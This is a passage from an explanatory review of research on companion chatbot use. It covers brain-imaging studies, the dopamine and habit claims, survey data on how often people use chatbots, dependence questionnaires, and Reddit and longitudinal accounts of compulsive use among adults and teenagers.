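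In one question, the students rated how much they used AI for socio-emotional support, such as confiding in it or forming a friendship or romance with it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.2, and only 6.8% of the students, about 15 people, reported frequent use of this kind.

Students who reported more socio-emotional use tended to have less grey matter in a region covering part of the left superior temporal gyrus and the amygdala, areas involved in processing social and emotional information. They also reported somewhat more depression (r = .19) and social anxiety (r = .15). Students who used AI more often overall tended to have more grey matter in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in planning and control, and slightly better grades.

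A structural scan cannot show dopamine activity because it measures the size and shape of brain tissue. The students were also not using a chatbot during the scan. None of the regions whose volume varied with use was in the midbrain, which contains the dopamine neurons discussed above, or in the striatum, one of the main areas they connect to. That doesn't count against a role for dopamine, because a region can be very active without being larger or smaller.

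A single scan also cannot show what caused the difference. Emotional use of AI might change the brain over time, or people with less grey matter in these areas might be more likely to seek emotional support from AI. Depression could also cause both the emotional use and the lower grey matter volume. Earlier research has linked depression to lower volume in the same regions, and the brain analysis adjusted for age, sex and head size but not for depression.

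Wang and colleagues consider pre-existing differences a plausible explanation and call for studies that follow people over time. They are less careful in their abstract, where they describe AI tools as having "distinct effects" depending on how people use them. The study had few frequent socio-emotional users and relied on a single survey question, so the finding is a reason to re-examine these regions in a larger group of companion chatbot users.

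### Recordings of brain activity

Other researchers have recorded brain activity while people interacted with an AI system, or with something they believed was one. Several used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals at the scalp. EEG can show when the brain responds to a word or picture to within thousandths of a second, but it does not measure dopamine.

In *A funny companion*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) gave 57 Mandarin speakers the same prepared puns, telling some that the jokes came from an AI companion and others that they came from a person. Both groups found the puns about equally funny. Those who believed an AI was joking showed a smaller N400, a brain response linked to the effort of making sense of a word. They also showed a larger late positive potential, a slower response linked to emotional evaluation.

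Rao and colleagues suggest that people expected little of the AI and revised their opinion when its jokes were good. This revision concerns beliefs about the joke-teller, though it resembles a prediction error. The experiment did not test whether a good joke made anyone want to return to the chatbot.

In a second EEG experiment, the late positive potential changed in the opposite direction. In *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people random judgements of themselves that supposedly came from another person, ChatGPT or an invented AI described as conscious. The late positive potential was larger for feedback from the supposed human than from either AI, and larger for positive feedback than for negative or neutral.

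Receiving a pun is very different from receiving a personal judgement, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but they make it hard to say that the brain responds more, or less, to AI in general. *Gender effect in human–machine communication*, another EEG study, compared responses to male and female virtual chatbots. It reported on an early signal related to attention, which has little bearing on reward.

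Functional MRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, including in the deep regions where dopamine neurons connect. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) scanned 25 people during live conversations with a human and a robot. It examined brain activity related to talk about thoughts and feelings, not activity related to reward, but it showed that people can hold a fairly natural conversation with a machine inside a scanner.

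*Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the study that seems most relevant to attachment, in which researchers recorded the brain activity of 42 women while they recalled their boyfriends and some attractive virtual characters. For the more interactive characters, the activity resembled the pattern associated with real romantic love. However, the women were remembering characters they had met briefly for the experiment, and Hedrih mentions no measure of dopamine. Two experiences can also produce similar patterns of brain activity without sharing the same chemistry.

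*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) examined activity in two parts of children's prefrontal cortex during storytelling with a chatbot, a parent or both, and how this activity related to their tendency to treat the chatbot as human.

These studies measured processes such as attention, understanding, emotional evaluation or thinking about other minds, but none measured dopamine or tested whether a brain response to chatbot replies shrinks as the replies become expected. Most also had participants do short laboratory tasks instead of using their own long-standing chatbots. No published studies of companion chatbot users appear to have used positron emission tomography (PET), which can detect dopamine release, or drugs that alter dopamine.

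### How to test the dopamine claim

Each available method would answer a different part of the question.

| Method | What it measures | What it could show about chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electrical signals at the scalp | Whether the brain quickly registers a reply as better or worse than expected |
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen | Whether reward regions respond to the reply, the cue or both |
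| PET with a suitable tracer | Changes in dopamine release over minutes | Whether a conversation releases more dopamine than another activity |
| Dopamine-blocking drug | Changes in behaviour and ratings | Whether people need normal dopamine activity to want the conversation |

EEG would be the cheapest method to start with. *The Influence of Facial Attractiveness and Advice Feedback on Advisors' Subsequent Willingness* describes feedback-related negativity, a signal that appears 200 to 300 milliseconds after feedback and is mainly linked to reward prediction error. Researchers could have people rate how good they expect each chatbot reply to be and then how good it was, and test whether the signal varies with the difference between the two ratings, though it would be an indirect sign of dopamine at best.

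A drug experiment would test the claim most directly, because researchers would change dopamine activity and then measure behavior. Regular companion chatbot users would take a dopamine-blocking drug on one laboratory visit and a placebo on another, without knowing which was which. On each visit they would chat with their usual companion and rate how much they enjoyed the conversation. They could then press a key repeatedly to earn more time with the companion.

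If dopamine supports wanting, as Robinson and Berridge argue, people should press less after taking the drug but enjoy the conversation just as much. They might also press less because the drug makes them tired, so the researchers would need to check their alertness and how fast they can press when no reward is at stake. Testing a second reward, such as a favourite podcast, would also help. If people worked less for both, dopamine would matter to chatbot use as it does to many other pleasures, but this wouldn't show that chatbots are unusually compelling.

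Testing whether chatbots create a growing desire would require a longer study. Researchers could randomly assign new users to a companion chatbot or another enjoyable app, then scan their brains at the start and again after at least three months while showing them the app's icon and new replies. A shift in the brain response from the replies to the icon would match Schultz's account. If the response to the icon kept growing and people wanted the chatbot more without enjoying it more, sensitised wanting would be a better explanation.

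Repeated scans matter because reward responses can change as a relationship develops. Dolan (2026), in *The surprising way the brain's dopamine-rich reward center adapts*, describes a study of the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Early in a romance, it responded differently to a partner than to a friend, but the difference tended to fade in more established relationships. A single scan of Replika users might find a strong response in new users that later disappears, or miss that earlier response in long-term users.

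## How often and how long people use companion chatbots

A typical regular user of a companion chatbot talks to it a few times a week, for less than half an hour at a time. A small group uses chatbots far more and accounts for much of the emotional conversation. The claims about habit and reward learning are mostly about frequent users, so it matters how many there are.

### National surveys of adults and teenagers

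In February 2026, 24% of US adults used an AI chatbot of some kind every day and 51% didn't use one at all, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 42% of adults said they ever used chatbots to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. About one in five adults under 30 used them for emotional support.

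Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because they define companion use more broadly. Elon University surveyed US adults in May 2026 for *The Rise of AI Companions*, which shares its title with the earlier paper on how users describe their chatbots. It classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", meaning they had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including entertainment. Only 20% of this group had used one because they felt lonely. They make up about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%.

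Of the people Elon classed as companion users, 36% used chatbots daily and 37% a few times a week. Most used general-purpose chatbots. In the past six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. The frequency question covered use for any purpose, so someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes every day but talks to it about a bad day only once a month counts as a daily user.

*The Rise of AI Companions* reports that 66% of daily chatbot users qualified as companion users, compared with 30% of people who used chatbots a few times a year. Frequent use may lead people to confide in a chatbot, but daily users also have more chances to use it for at least one of the seven purposes that count as companion use.

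Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults in May and found that 65% had never used a companion app, 10% had used one once, 17% had used one several times and 8% called themselves frequent users. The 8% looks high next to the 4% of adults who told Pew that they ever used a chatbot for companionship. Some Verasight respondents may have counted ChatGPT as a companion app, and respondents decided for themselves what "frequent" meant.

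Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports even higher figures from a December 2025 survey for George Mason University. Of the 507 participants, 53.6% used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15% did so every day. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's finding, two months later, that only about half of adults used chatbots for anything. The smaller survey may have attracted unusually many chatbot users, so Pew's figures are safer to rely on.

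The best recent figures for teenagers come from a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 28% used chatbots daily, according to iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025). Fewer had used them for personal conversation. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% had ever got emotional support from a chatbot, and Pew Research Center reports that 16% had used one for casual conversation.

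The share of adults or teenagers who use chatbots for companionship every day is still uncertain. Pew's and Elon's frequency figures cover chatbot use for any purpose, and Verasight's "frequent users" may not be daily users. The George Mason survey asked about daily use for stress and mental health, but its figure of 15% is probably too high, since only 10% of adults told Pew that they ever used chatbots for emotional support.

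### Regular users of companion apps

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least once a week for a month or more. Most used Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika. Forty-two per cent logged on a few times a week and 15% every day, according to *Supportive?*, a short MIT Media Lab article about the research. More than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

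Sessions were usually much shorter than that. About 35% of participants said theirs lasted under 15 minutes and 43% said 15 to 30 minutes, while just over 1% reported sessions of more than four hours. Three 20-minute conversations a week add up to an hour. When people repeat a health behavior once a day, the median time to form a habit is 66 days. Someone who has three chatbot conversations a week would take 22 weeks to have 66 of them.

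People who had tried an app and given it up could not take part, so the average person who downloads one probably uses it less than the participants did. The participants came from an online research panel and answered in 2024 or earlier.

Character.AI users reported spending more time. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used the platform. It is a later version of the paper in which 51% of users described their chatbots as friends, companions or partners. Participants estimated their daily use over the past week, and the average answer fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes". Half an hour a day would be three and a half hours a week. All participants had used the platform for more than a month and had talked to at least three different characters, which would have excluded many casual users.

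Participants also rated the statement "Character chatbots have become part of my daily routine" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.51, slightly above neutral, and answers varied widely. This is some evidence that chatbot use had become routine, but not that it had become automatic.

The study also collected chat histories, which are better evidence than memory, from 237 participants who donated them. These histories contained 4,664 conversations and 464,687 messages, or about 20 conversations per person and 100 messages per conversation. Each conversation starts with the character's greeting and can presumably continue over several sittings, so the counts don't measure how often people opened the app or how long they stayed.

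The donors may also have been unusual users. They chose which conversations to share, and it is unclear how their use compared with that of non-donors. The paper's text describes them as more intensive users, but its regression table indicates that more intensive users were less likely to donate.

### Heavy users in ChatGPT's records

Companies can see exactly when people use their chatbots and how much they write. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study led by OpenAI, used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. The study concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud.

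For each day of the study, the researchers identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and tracked them from then on. About 6,000 of these heavy users spoke mainly English. For most of the signs, the majority of these users showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth of users for each sign showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

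"Heavy" here means sending a very large number of messages on at least one day. Ruth's four-hour Sunday sessions might qualify if she had them with ChatGPT, but her eight short greetings a day would not. In a separate survey of heavy users and randomly chosen voice users, most people in both groups did not consider ChatGPT a friend, and the heavy users were only slightly more likely to, so heavy use is not necessarily emotional use.

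Phang and colleagues also tested whether emotional use grew over time among heavy users with at least 14 days of activity. For most of them it stayed level or declined, but for a small number it rose steadily. The researchers could not tell from the records whether the increase was caused by ChatGPT's behaviour or by something in those people's lives, such as a bereavement.

Records like these can show very precisely when people use chatbots. For example, they might show that Anil, the bedtime Replika user, opened a chatbot at 10.40 pm on 26 of the past 30 nights. That would be strong evidence of a routine, but not of a habit.

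### Why averages can mislead

When a few people account for most of the emotional use, the average may not describe anyone. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot. Ninety of them have 20 conversations a month, of which 1% are emotional. The other ten have 100 a month, and half are emotional. Overall, about 19% of conversations are emotional, which is far from the share in either group.

| | 90 light users | 10 heavy users | All 100 |
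|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per person each month | 20 | 100 | 28 |
| Emotional conversations per person each month | 0.2 | 50 | 5.2 |
| Share of all conversations | 64% | 36% | 100% |
| Share of all emotional conversations | 3% | 97% | 100% |

The group averages about five emotional conversations a month, but nobody in it is close to that average. Ninety people have one every five months, and ten have more than one a day. If those ten doubled their use, the group's average number of conversations of all kinds would rise by 36%, from 28 to 38, even though the other 90 had changed nothing.

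The real figures could be more or less lopsided than in this example. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that any effects on the small group may not show up in platform-wide averages. A median would describe the ordinary user better but would not reflect heavy users. Researchers therefore need to report how use is spread across people and recruit enough heavy users to study them separately. A random sample of 400 people from this imaginary group would include only about 40 heavy users.

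### Session length, loneliness and well-being

Liu and colleagues found that people with longer sessions were slightly lonelier (r = .10), but session length accounted for about 1% of the differences in loneliness. How often people used chatbots had no clear association with loneliness (r = .05). After the researchers controlled for personality, social network size and problematic use, session length no longer predicted loneliness. Problematic use did, but less strongly than neuroticism and a small social network.

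Problematic use here means a high score on a questionnaire about unhealthy use, adapted from research on internet use. These scores statistically linked session length to loneliness, in that people with longer sessions tended to score higher, and people who scored higher tended to be lonelier. Suppose two people each talk to Replika for an hour at a time, but only one of them keeps trying and failing to cut down. In this model, that person is likely to be lonelier than the other.

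Session length was very weakly linked to loneliness through problematic use. Sessions one standard deviation longer went with only about 0.02 standard deviations more loneliness. After adding a second possible link, through social network size, the researchers could not distinguish the total from zero.

The survey also can't show which came first, since lonely people might lose control of their use and have longer sessions as a result.

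Zhang and colleagues examined how well-being relates to what they called intensity. Their intensity score combined daily time with answers to six other questions, including how many chatbots the person felt at ease with, whether they were proud of using them, and whether they would be sorry to lose them. The score therefore measures attachment as much as time, and it does not include how many times a day a person opens the app.

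People with higher intensity scores generally reported higher well-being, while the 12% who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. More intense use went with higher well-being among people with another main purpose (a coefficient of .30), but the two were almost unrelated among companionship users (a coefficient .31 lower, or about −.01). The researchers identified companionship use in three ways, and this difference in coefficients appeared for only one of them.

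According to Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, the study found that users with small social networks felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. But the study measured well-being only once, so it could not detect a change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who use chatbots intensely for company may get into the habit of turning to them instead of people, and that unhappy people may also be more likely to use chatbots this way. Only research that follows the same people over time, as a later study of Character.AI users does, can begin to separate these explanations.

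### How questionnaires measure dependence

Most questionnaires on chatbot dependence borrow from research on earlier technologies. Liu and colleagues shortened and adapted a scale of problematic internet use that the communication researcher Scott Caplan published in 2010. Caplan's model has three core symptoms: preferring to socialise online because it feels safer or more comfortable than meeting in person, going online to improve one's mood, and deficient self-regulation, which means thinking obsessively about the internet and being unable to control one's use.

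Fröbel, Louis and Kenning, in *On the Dark Side of AI Companions*, applied this model to 280 Replika users and 274 Character.AI users. They replaced the general preference for online company with a preference for the chatbot itself and added separate questions about loneliness and "pathological" chatbot use.

In both groups, people who preferred the chatbot more strongly also reported using it more to manage their mood and having less control over their use. People with less control reported more pathological use, and this association was stronger among lonely users. But using the chatbot to manage mood was not significantly associated with poor control once the researchers accounted for preference.

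The strength of the associations is unclear. The coefficient linking preference to poor control was .88 for Replika and .95 for Character.AI. If these coefficients were standardised, .95 would mean that preference alone explained about 90% of the differences in control, but the paper reports that the model explained about 55%. The researchers did not measure how often or how long people used their chatbots, so the results can't show whether frequent users were more likely to have lost control.

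### Is it addiction?

One objection to these questionnaires is that they treat ordinary enjoyment as illness. In Caplan's model, preferring online company and using it to feel better are both symptoms. Companies often market companion chatbots as a remedy for loneliness, so using one as advertised could raise a person's score. Phoning a friend after a bad day is also a way of managing mood, and few people would call that a symptom. Fröbel and colleagues found no clear link between mood management and poor control in either of their samples, which gives this objection some support.

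Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) also caution in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that researchers have not sufficiently validated the scales, and that some may confuse emotional with practical dependence. A student who panics because ChatGPT is down the night before a deadline could score high without ever having used it for company. Other scales ask about emotional attachment but not about signs of dependence.

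The review also cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. A label that applies to three-quarters of users is of little use for identifying the people who need help.

Liu and colleagues sorted their participants into seven types, two of which had the highest scores for problematic use. The "Lonely Moderate Users" were very lonely, while the "Fulfilled Dependent Users" used chatbots heavily but were less lonely than average and reported that chatbots had helped their social lives. The average participant fitted another type about as well as their own, so the types are better read as rough descriptions than as distinct kinds of people.

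The scales' questions about deficient self-regulation measure something other than enjoyment. A person who keeps trying to stop and can't has a problem, however pleasant the conversations are. The scores also reflect more than frequent use. In Liu and colleagues' survey, the correlation between frequency and problematic use was .34, so they shared only about 11% of their variation. Problematic use also predicted loneliness, while frequency did not. A "fulfilled" user who isn't lonely may still be losing sleep or neglecting work.

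This is a good response to the criticism that the scales only measure frequent use under another name. It is less convincing when the criticism is about enjoyable use, since a person's total score can still rise because they like the chatbot and find it comforting. Researchers could largely solve this problem by reporting loss of control and harm separately from preference and mood.

Even a high score on these questionnaires would not show that chatbots had caused the problem. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. "Dependence" is a reasonable word for people who report distress, loss of control or harm, but "addiction" implies a distinct disorder, which the questionnaires could not establish.

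## What users say about routine and compulsive use

Users can describe what they were doing just before they opened a chatbot and what they got out of the conversation, which a dependence score can't show. Their accounts give far more detail than a survey does about how chatbot use fits into a day, but they are a poor guide to how many people use chatbots that way.

### Conversations at regular points in the day

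Eom and Renner (2026, *Interpersonalized Affordances*) interviewed 20 adults who had used an AI companion for four months to five years. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid, and others used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

One participant has coffee with their companion in the morning, checks in around lunch and again later in the day, and spends the evening with him. Another opens a voice chat while getting ready in the morning and talks through what they need to do that day, which they compare to keeping a diary. A third chats on the couch in the evening, with the television on, after their husband has gone upstairs to program.

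A fourth participant has no set time for talking to ChatGPT. They feel the need to tell someone "every time something happens to me, or every time I have a thought", and ChatGPT is available. Eom and Renner point out that people maintain close relationships partly by describing their days in this way.

For the participant on the couch, the cue is probably their husband going upstairs, or the couch and television. The reward seems to be feeling understood. They say the AI "just gets me", and their late father was the one person who had really understood them. The same cue may recur in the same room on many evenings, and such repetition builds habits. An evening when the husband stayed downstairs would help to show which cue matters, or whether the participant just chats when alone.

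For the participant who narrates the day to ChatGPT, the cue is an event or a thought, and the reward is being listened to and sometimes getting new ideas. Events and thoughts can occur anywhere, so this person could talk to ChatGPT very often without a daily routine. The need to tell someone sounds a little compulsive, but this person may well have had it before ChatGPT existed.

Eom and Renner don't quote either participant on whether starting a conversation takes a decision. The participant with four regular conversations a day says "I will check in with them around lunch", which could equally describe a plan or a habit. The interviews are good evidence of routine, but they don't show whether the routine is habitual.

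### Routines that comfort, settle or end

Many users say the regularity is useful. The participant who plans the day aloud also talks to the companion at 2 am about anxieties that feel too repetitive to take to friends, and finds that talking eventually gets them "out of my system". The one who chats on the couch uses AI to track symptoms and moods between medical appointments, and says it usually notices what they have missed. Another finds it comforting when the chatbot mentions someone they have lost, because it means they are not alone in remembering that person.

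Not all of these users are isolated. One recently divorced participant deals with more than a hundred people a day at work but misses deeper conversation. Another says talking to an AI has made them more confident and "more hungry" for company in general.

ChatGPT and Replika users in a study by Manoli and colleagues valued a companion that was always available and never lost patience. In comments on Rupprechter's survey of 164 Character.AI users, a 16-year-old said she turned to chatbots for comfort when she needed help and her next therapy session was a week away. Another participant said their chatbot helped with severe depression.

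Users' reports of benefit should be taken as seriously as their reports of harm, since both come from people judging their own lives. Someone who feels calmer after talking to a companion at 2 am can reliably report that feeling, but it doesn't show whether a year of such conversations reduces or prolongs their anxiety. Eom and Renner accept that retrospective accounts can't establish whether companions improve well-being, deepen isolation or produce dependence.

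Participants' use also changed in different directions over time. One participant created a character to help with a new healthcare job, began talking to her about other things and eventually called her a friend. Another started with simple requests, such as a cookie recipe, and ended up using Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT for emotional support.

One participant, who had since married, said their conversations with the chatbot had become less frequent and "much less sexual", but the bond remained. They compared it to "a little zoo that lives in my computer", which they like to check on. Another participant was using Claude to cope with a stressful period and expected to stop when that period ended.

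One participant had used a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to analyse their social interactions, then deleted it because they could now do this themselves. Six months is almost three times the 66-day median for forming a health habit. Each conversation may have remained a deliberate choice, or the participant may have formed a habit that ended when they deleted the chatbot.

### What a "dopamine hit" can mean

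The phrase "dopamine hit" comes from Rupprechter and Dienlin's *It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots*, the preregistered survey of 550 people. The survey mainly tested whether people become more attached to chatbots that seem more human. The researchers found a strong association, which they attributed partly to the benefits users got from their chatbots and partly to how users interacted with them.

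In the qualitative responses, users described emotional support, role-play and help with getting things done. One participant said chatbots "gave me a new life". Users also described worries about dependence, social withdrawal and privacy.

Rupprechter and colleagues quote only the words "dopamine hit" in *AI-RP*. They do not report how many people said this or what they were doing when they felt it.

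A user's report of a "dopamine hit" shows that the chatbot felt rewarding or hard to resist, not that dopamine rose. The phrase also doesn't distinguish liking from wanting, since "hit" could mean a moment of pleasure or the relief of giving in to an urge.

An interviewer could learn more by asking users when the feeling comes and whether they enjoy the conversation. Someone who feels a jolt when the phone buzzes but is bored two minutes into the chat is describing wanting without much liking, while someone who looks forward to the chat and enjoys all of it is describing both. Such answers could show which theory of reward better fits users' experience.

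### Who writes about chatbots on Reddit

Someone who chats with Replika over coffee before work has little reason to post about it on Reddit. People who do post are more likely to be struggling or devoted, and researchers can find either group there if they look for it. Eom and Renner recruited all their participants through Reddit forums, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/ILoveMyReplika, so they probably reached unusually committed users.

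Two other studies sought out accounts of problematic use. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 forums, including only those whose writers reported their own addictive use. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, searched a Character.AI forum for terms such as "addict", "obsess", "craving" and "I can't live without". A language model and then the researchers narrowed the results to 318 posts by users who appeared to be aged 13 to 17.

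Neither collection can show how common compulsive use is, because the share of compulsive users who post about it is unknown. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users and researchers find 100 people posting about compulsive use. If one in ten compulsive users posts about it, there are 1,000 of them, or 1% of all users. If only one in 200 does, there are 20,000, or 20%.

Shen and colleagues describe in detail people who neglect their work and repeatedly fail to stop using chatbots. They are replying to critics of the idea of chatbot addiction, who have argued that there is too little evidence of users suffering harm or being unable to function normally. The posts are a fair answer to doubts that such people exist, but they can't show whether the chatbot caused their difficulties.

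### Three patterns of compulsive use

Shen and colleagues identified three patterns in the posts. The type was unclear in the other 110 entries.

| Pattern | Entries | What users described |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist role-play | 125 | Becoming absorbed in fictional worlds and characters, often in preference to their own lives |
| Attachment to a simulated companion | 86 | Treating a chatbot as a partner, friend or therapist and putting it before other people |
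| Endless questioning | 13 | Asking question after question until it interfered with their work or well-being |

Role-play and attachment often overlapped, and the researchers classified each of those entries by the one that seemed dominant. Another 23 posts described compulsive sexual use, which was not strongly associated with any one pattern.

Shen and colleagues trace all three patterns to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. One role-player kept thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had started. In 22 entries, users already struggled with maladaptive daydreaming, or fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life. One of them said that Character.AI had made their daydreaming far more intense.

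Loneliness came up in 23 entries and was most closely linked to attachment. One user sometimes cried when they realised how much time they were spending on something imaginary. They carried on because it felt good, but it eventually left them lonely again.

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The chatbot dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour in 109 of them and interfered with other parts of life in 63. Forty-five described being unable to cut down, and 38 described distress at not being able to use it. A few people thought their writing had got worse. One person who was trying to quit dreamed of having relapsed and woke up believing their streak was over.

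The accounts include two kinds of reinforcement. The user who carried on because it felt good was gaining something pleasant. Another user, who felt extremely stressed, said that only chatting relieved the stress. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. It can keep someone coming back to conversations they hardly enjoy.

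Shen and colleagues did not find the usual form of tolerance, in which a person needs more and more time to get the same effect. Some users did spend longer with chatbots, but more often they opened additional conversations or found new tasks and kinds of support to ask for. The researchers suggest that this broadening may itself be a form of tolerance. That seems a stretch, because people also find more uses for ordinary tools that work well. The broadening fits poorly with the claim that frequent users keep returning to familiar topics.

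### Teenagers on Character.AI

Namvarpour and colleagues, a team led from Drexel University, studied posts written between January 2023 and April 2025. Teenagers could use Character.AI freely during that period, but the company began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025.

Teenagers most often gave emotional reasons for starting to use Character.AI. They described using it to cope with stress or distress in 39 posts, because they were lonely in 24, and for mental health support in 13. They mentioned creative projects in ten posts and boredom in eight. At least 70% of the posts included none of these reasons, and distressed teenagers may be more inclined than bored ones to explain why they started.

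In a collection of teenagers' posts about chatbot overuse, about a quarter described turning to AI companions for mental health advice or to cope with isolation. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* lists this figure as a key fact, but wrongly applies it to teenagers in general. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* correctly describes the sample as posts by teenagers who had written specifically about their dependency. In Pew Research Center's national survey, only 12% of American teenagers had ever got emotional support from a chatbot.

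Forty posts described putting Character.AI before everything else, 24 were coded for lost relationships and growing isolation, and 16 for abandoned hobbies. One teenager gave up drawing and writing fan fiction. Another used the site through break and lunch and skipped classes for it, and a third stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to it. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, an average of nearly 13 hours a day.

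Drexel University says that use which began as support or entertainment became dependency in many cases, but the researchers' counts give this only modest support. Thirteen posts described casual use that became serious, and five described needing more time or deeper involvement to stay satisfied. Other teenagers may have gone through the same thing without mentioning it, and a single post rarely records how someone's use developed.

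Some teenagers questioned whether they had a problem. One asked whether spending a lot of time on the site was really bad if it brought them joy. Twenty-seven posts expressed concern or uncertainty about whether their use was normal, so even this collection includes people who weren't sure they were dependent.

### Attempts to cut down or stop

In 60 of the 318 posts by teenagers, the writer was frustrated at using Character.AI too much, often because they wanted to stop and couldn't. Fifteen described stopping and then going back, which according to Neuroscience News happened days or weeks later. Five teenagers kept thinking about the characters after quitting, and one felt they had abandoned the characters. Six had tried similar sites.

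Others managed to stop or cut down. Namvarpour and colleagues found that teenagers commonly did so after recognising the harm, becoming more involved in life offline or losing patience with new restrictions on the site. Some people also set limits before a problem develops. One Character.AI user in Rupprechter's survey tried to chat only occasionally because "it disconnects me from reality".

Interruptions that users don't choose can be harder. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user described having a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. The study adds that an outage might not distress every user. Such panic is a sign of dependence, whereas someone with a mere habit might see the error message and carry on with their day.

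Shen and colleagues examined 79 entries in which users said whether an attempt to cut down had helped. The table shows the clearest results.

| What users tried | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting down or stopping, often by deleting the app or account | 13 | 15 |
| Hobbies or other creative outlets, among role-players | 18 | 1 |
| Spending more time with people, among those attached to a companion | 4 | 0 |
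| Spending more time with people, among role-players | 0 | 3 |

Role-players did best when they replaced the chatbot with a similar activity, such as writing stories, drawing or role-playing with other people. One user advised choosing hobbies that match the characters, such as trying new recipes if the characters were chefs. One person who was attached to a companion deleted the app for good, contacted old friends and made new ones.

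Research on habits offers a possible explanation. Deleting an app leaves the cue in place, so a person who always chatted in bed still gets into bed each night with nothing to do. With a sketchbook on the bedside table, they can respond to the same cue by drawing. But people who have found a hobby they love may be especially keen to recommend it, and some may have been ready to quit anyway. The results on spending time with people come from only seven entries, which is too few to guide anyone's choice.

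Shen and colleagues call cutting down or stopping "breaking the habit", but some of the relapses they describe don't look much like habit. One user reinstalled the app every time they deleted it. People can tap a familiar icon almost without noticing, but reinstalling an app means finding it, waiting for the download and probably logging in again, so someone who does this repeatedly seems to want the chatbot very much. The same user also said they always ended up opening chatbots when they tried to return to old hobbies, which sounds more automatic. They may have had both a habit and a strong desire to chat, in which case deleting the app would have interrupted the habit without reducing the desire.

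## Studies that follow the same users over months

A Reddit post about compulsive use describes one moment, often a bad one. Researchers who question the same people again months later can find out who has stopped, who has continued and whether the heavy users have cut back. They usually miss what happened in between, and many participants drop out.

### Character.AI users after a year

*Living with AI Companions*, by the team behind the first Character.AI survey, surveyed 1,182 adult users in the United States. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered again, of whom 331 still used chatbots and 108 had stopped.

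The main measure, interaction intensity, used the same seven questions about time and attachment as the first survey. Two questions asked whether chatting had become part of the person's everyday activity and daily routine, and another asked whether they felt out of touch without chatbots. Each question counted equally, so daily time made up a seventh of the score.

The table shows what went with a starting intensity one standard deviation higher.

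| Outcome a year later | Difference |
|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | 0.43 standard deviations higher |
| Companionship use | 0.32 standard deviations higher |
| Self-disclosure | 0.28 standard deviations higher |
| Still using chatbots | Odds multiplied by 1.95 |

About 75% of those who answered again were still using chatbots. If a person of average intensity had a 75% chance of still using them, nearly doubling the odds would raise that chance to about 85% for someone one standard deviation above average. Someone one standard deviation below average would have about a 61% chance.

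People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship at the start were no more likely to stay than other users (odds ratio 1.03). Greater self-disclosure did not predict staying either.

Zhang and colleagues scored the 108 people who had stopped as zero on all three kinds of engagement. The paper says in one place that these people had left Character.AI and in another that they no longer used chatbots, so some may have switched to a different chatbot and still been scored as zero. When the researchers excluded all 108, the link between earlier and later intensity rose to 0.52.

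The link between intense use and later companionship use was less certain. Among continuing users, it was 0.28 when they rated their own companionship use, but 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, when a language model judged companionship from their descriptions of the relationship. The evidence is good that intense use persists but mixed on whether it becomes more companion-like.

### Habit, lasting need or temperament

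Intensity could stay high from one year to the next because of habit, a lasting need such as chronic boredom, or a temperament that draws someone to stories and imaginary characters. Anil, who talks to Replika in bed, might score high in both years for any of these reasons.

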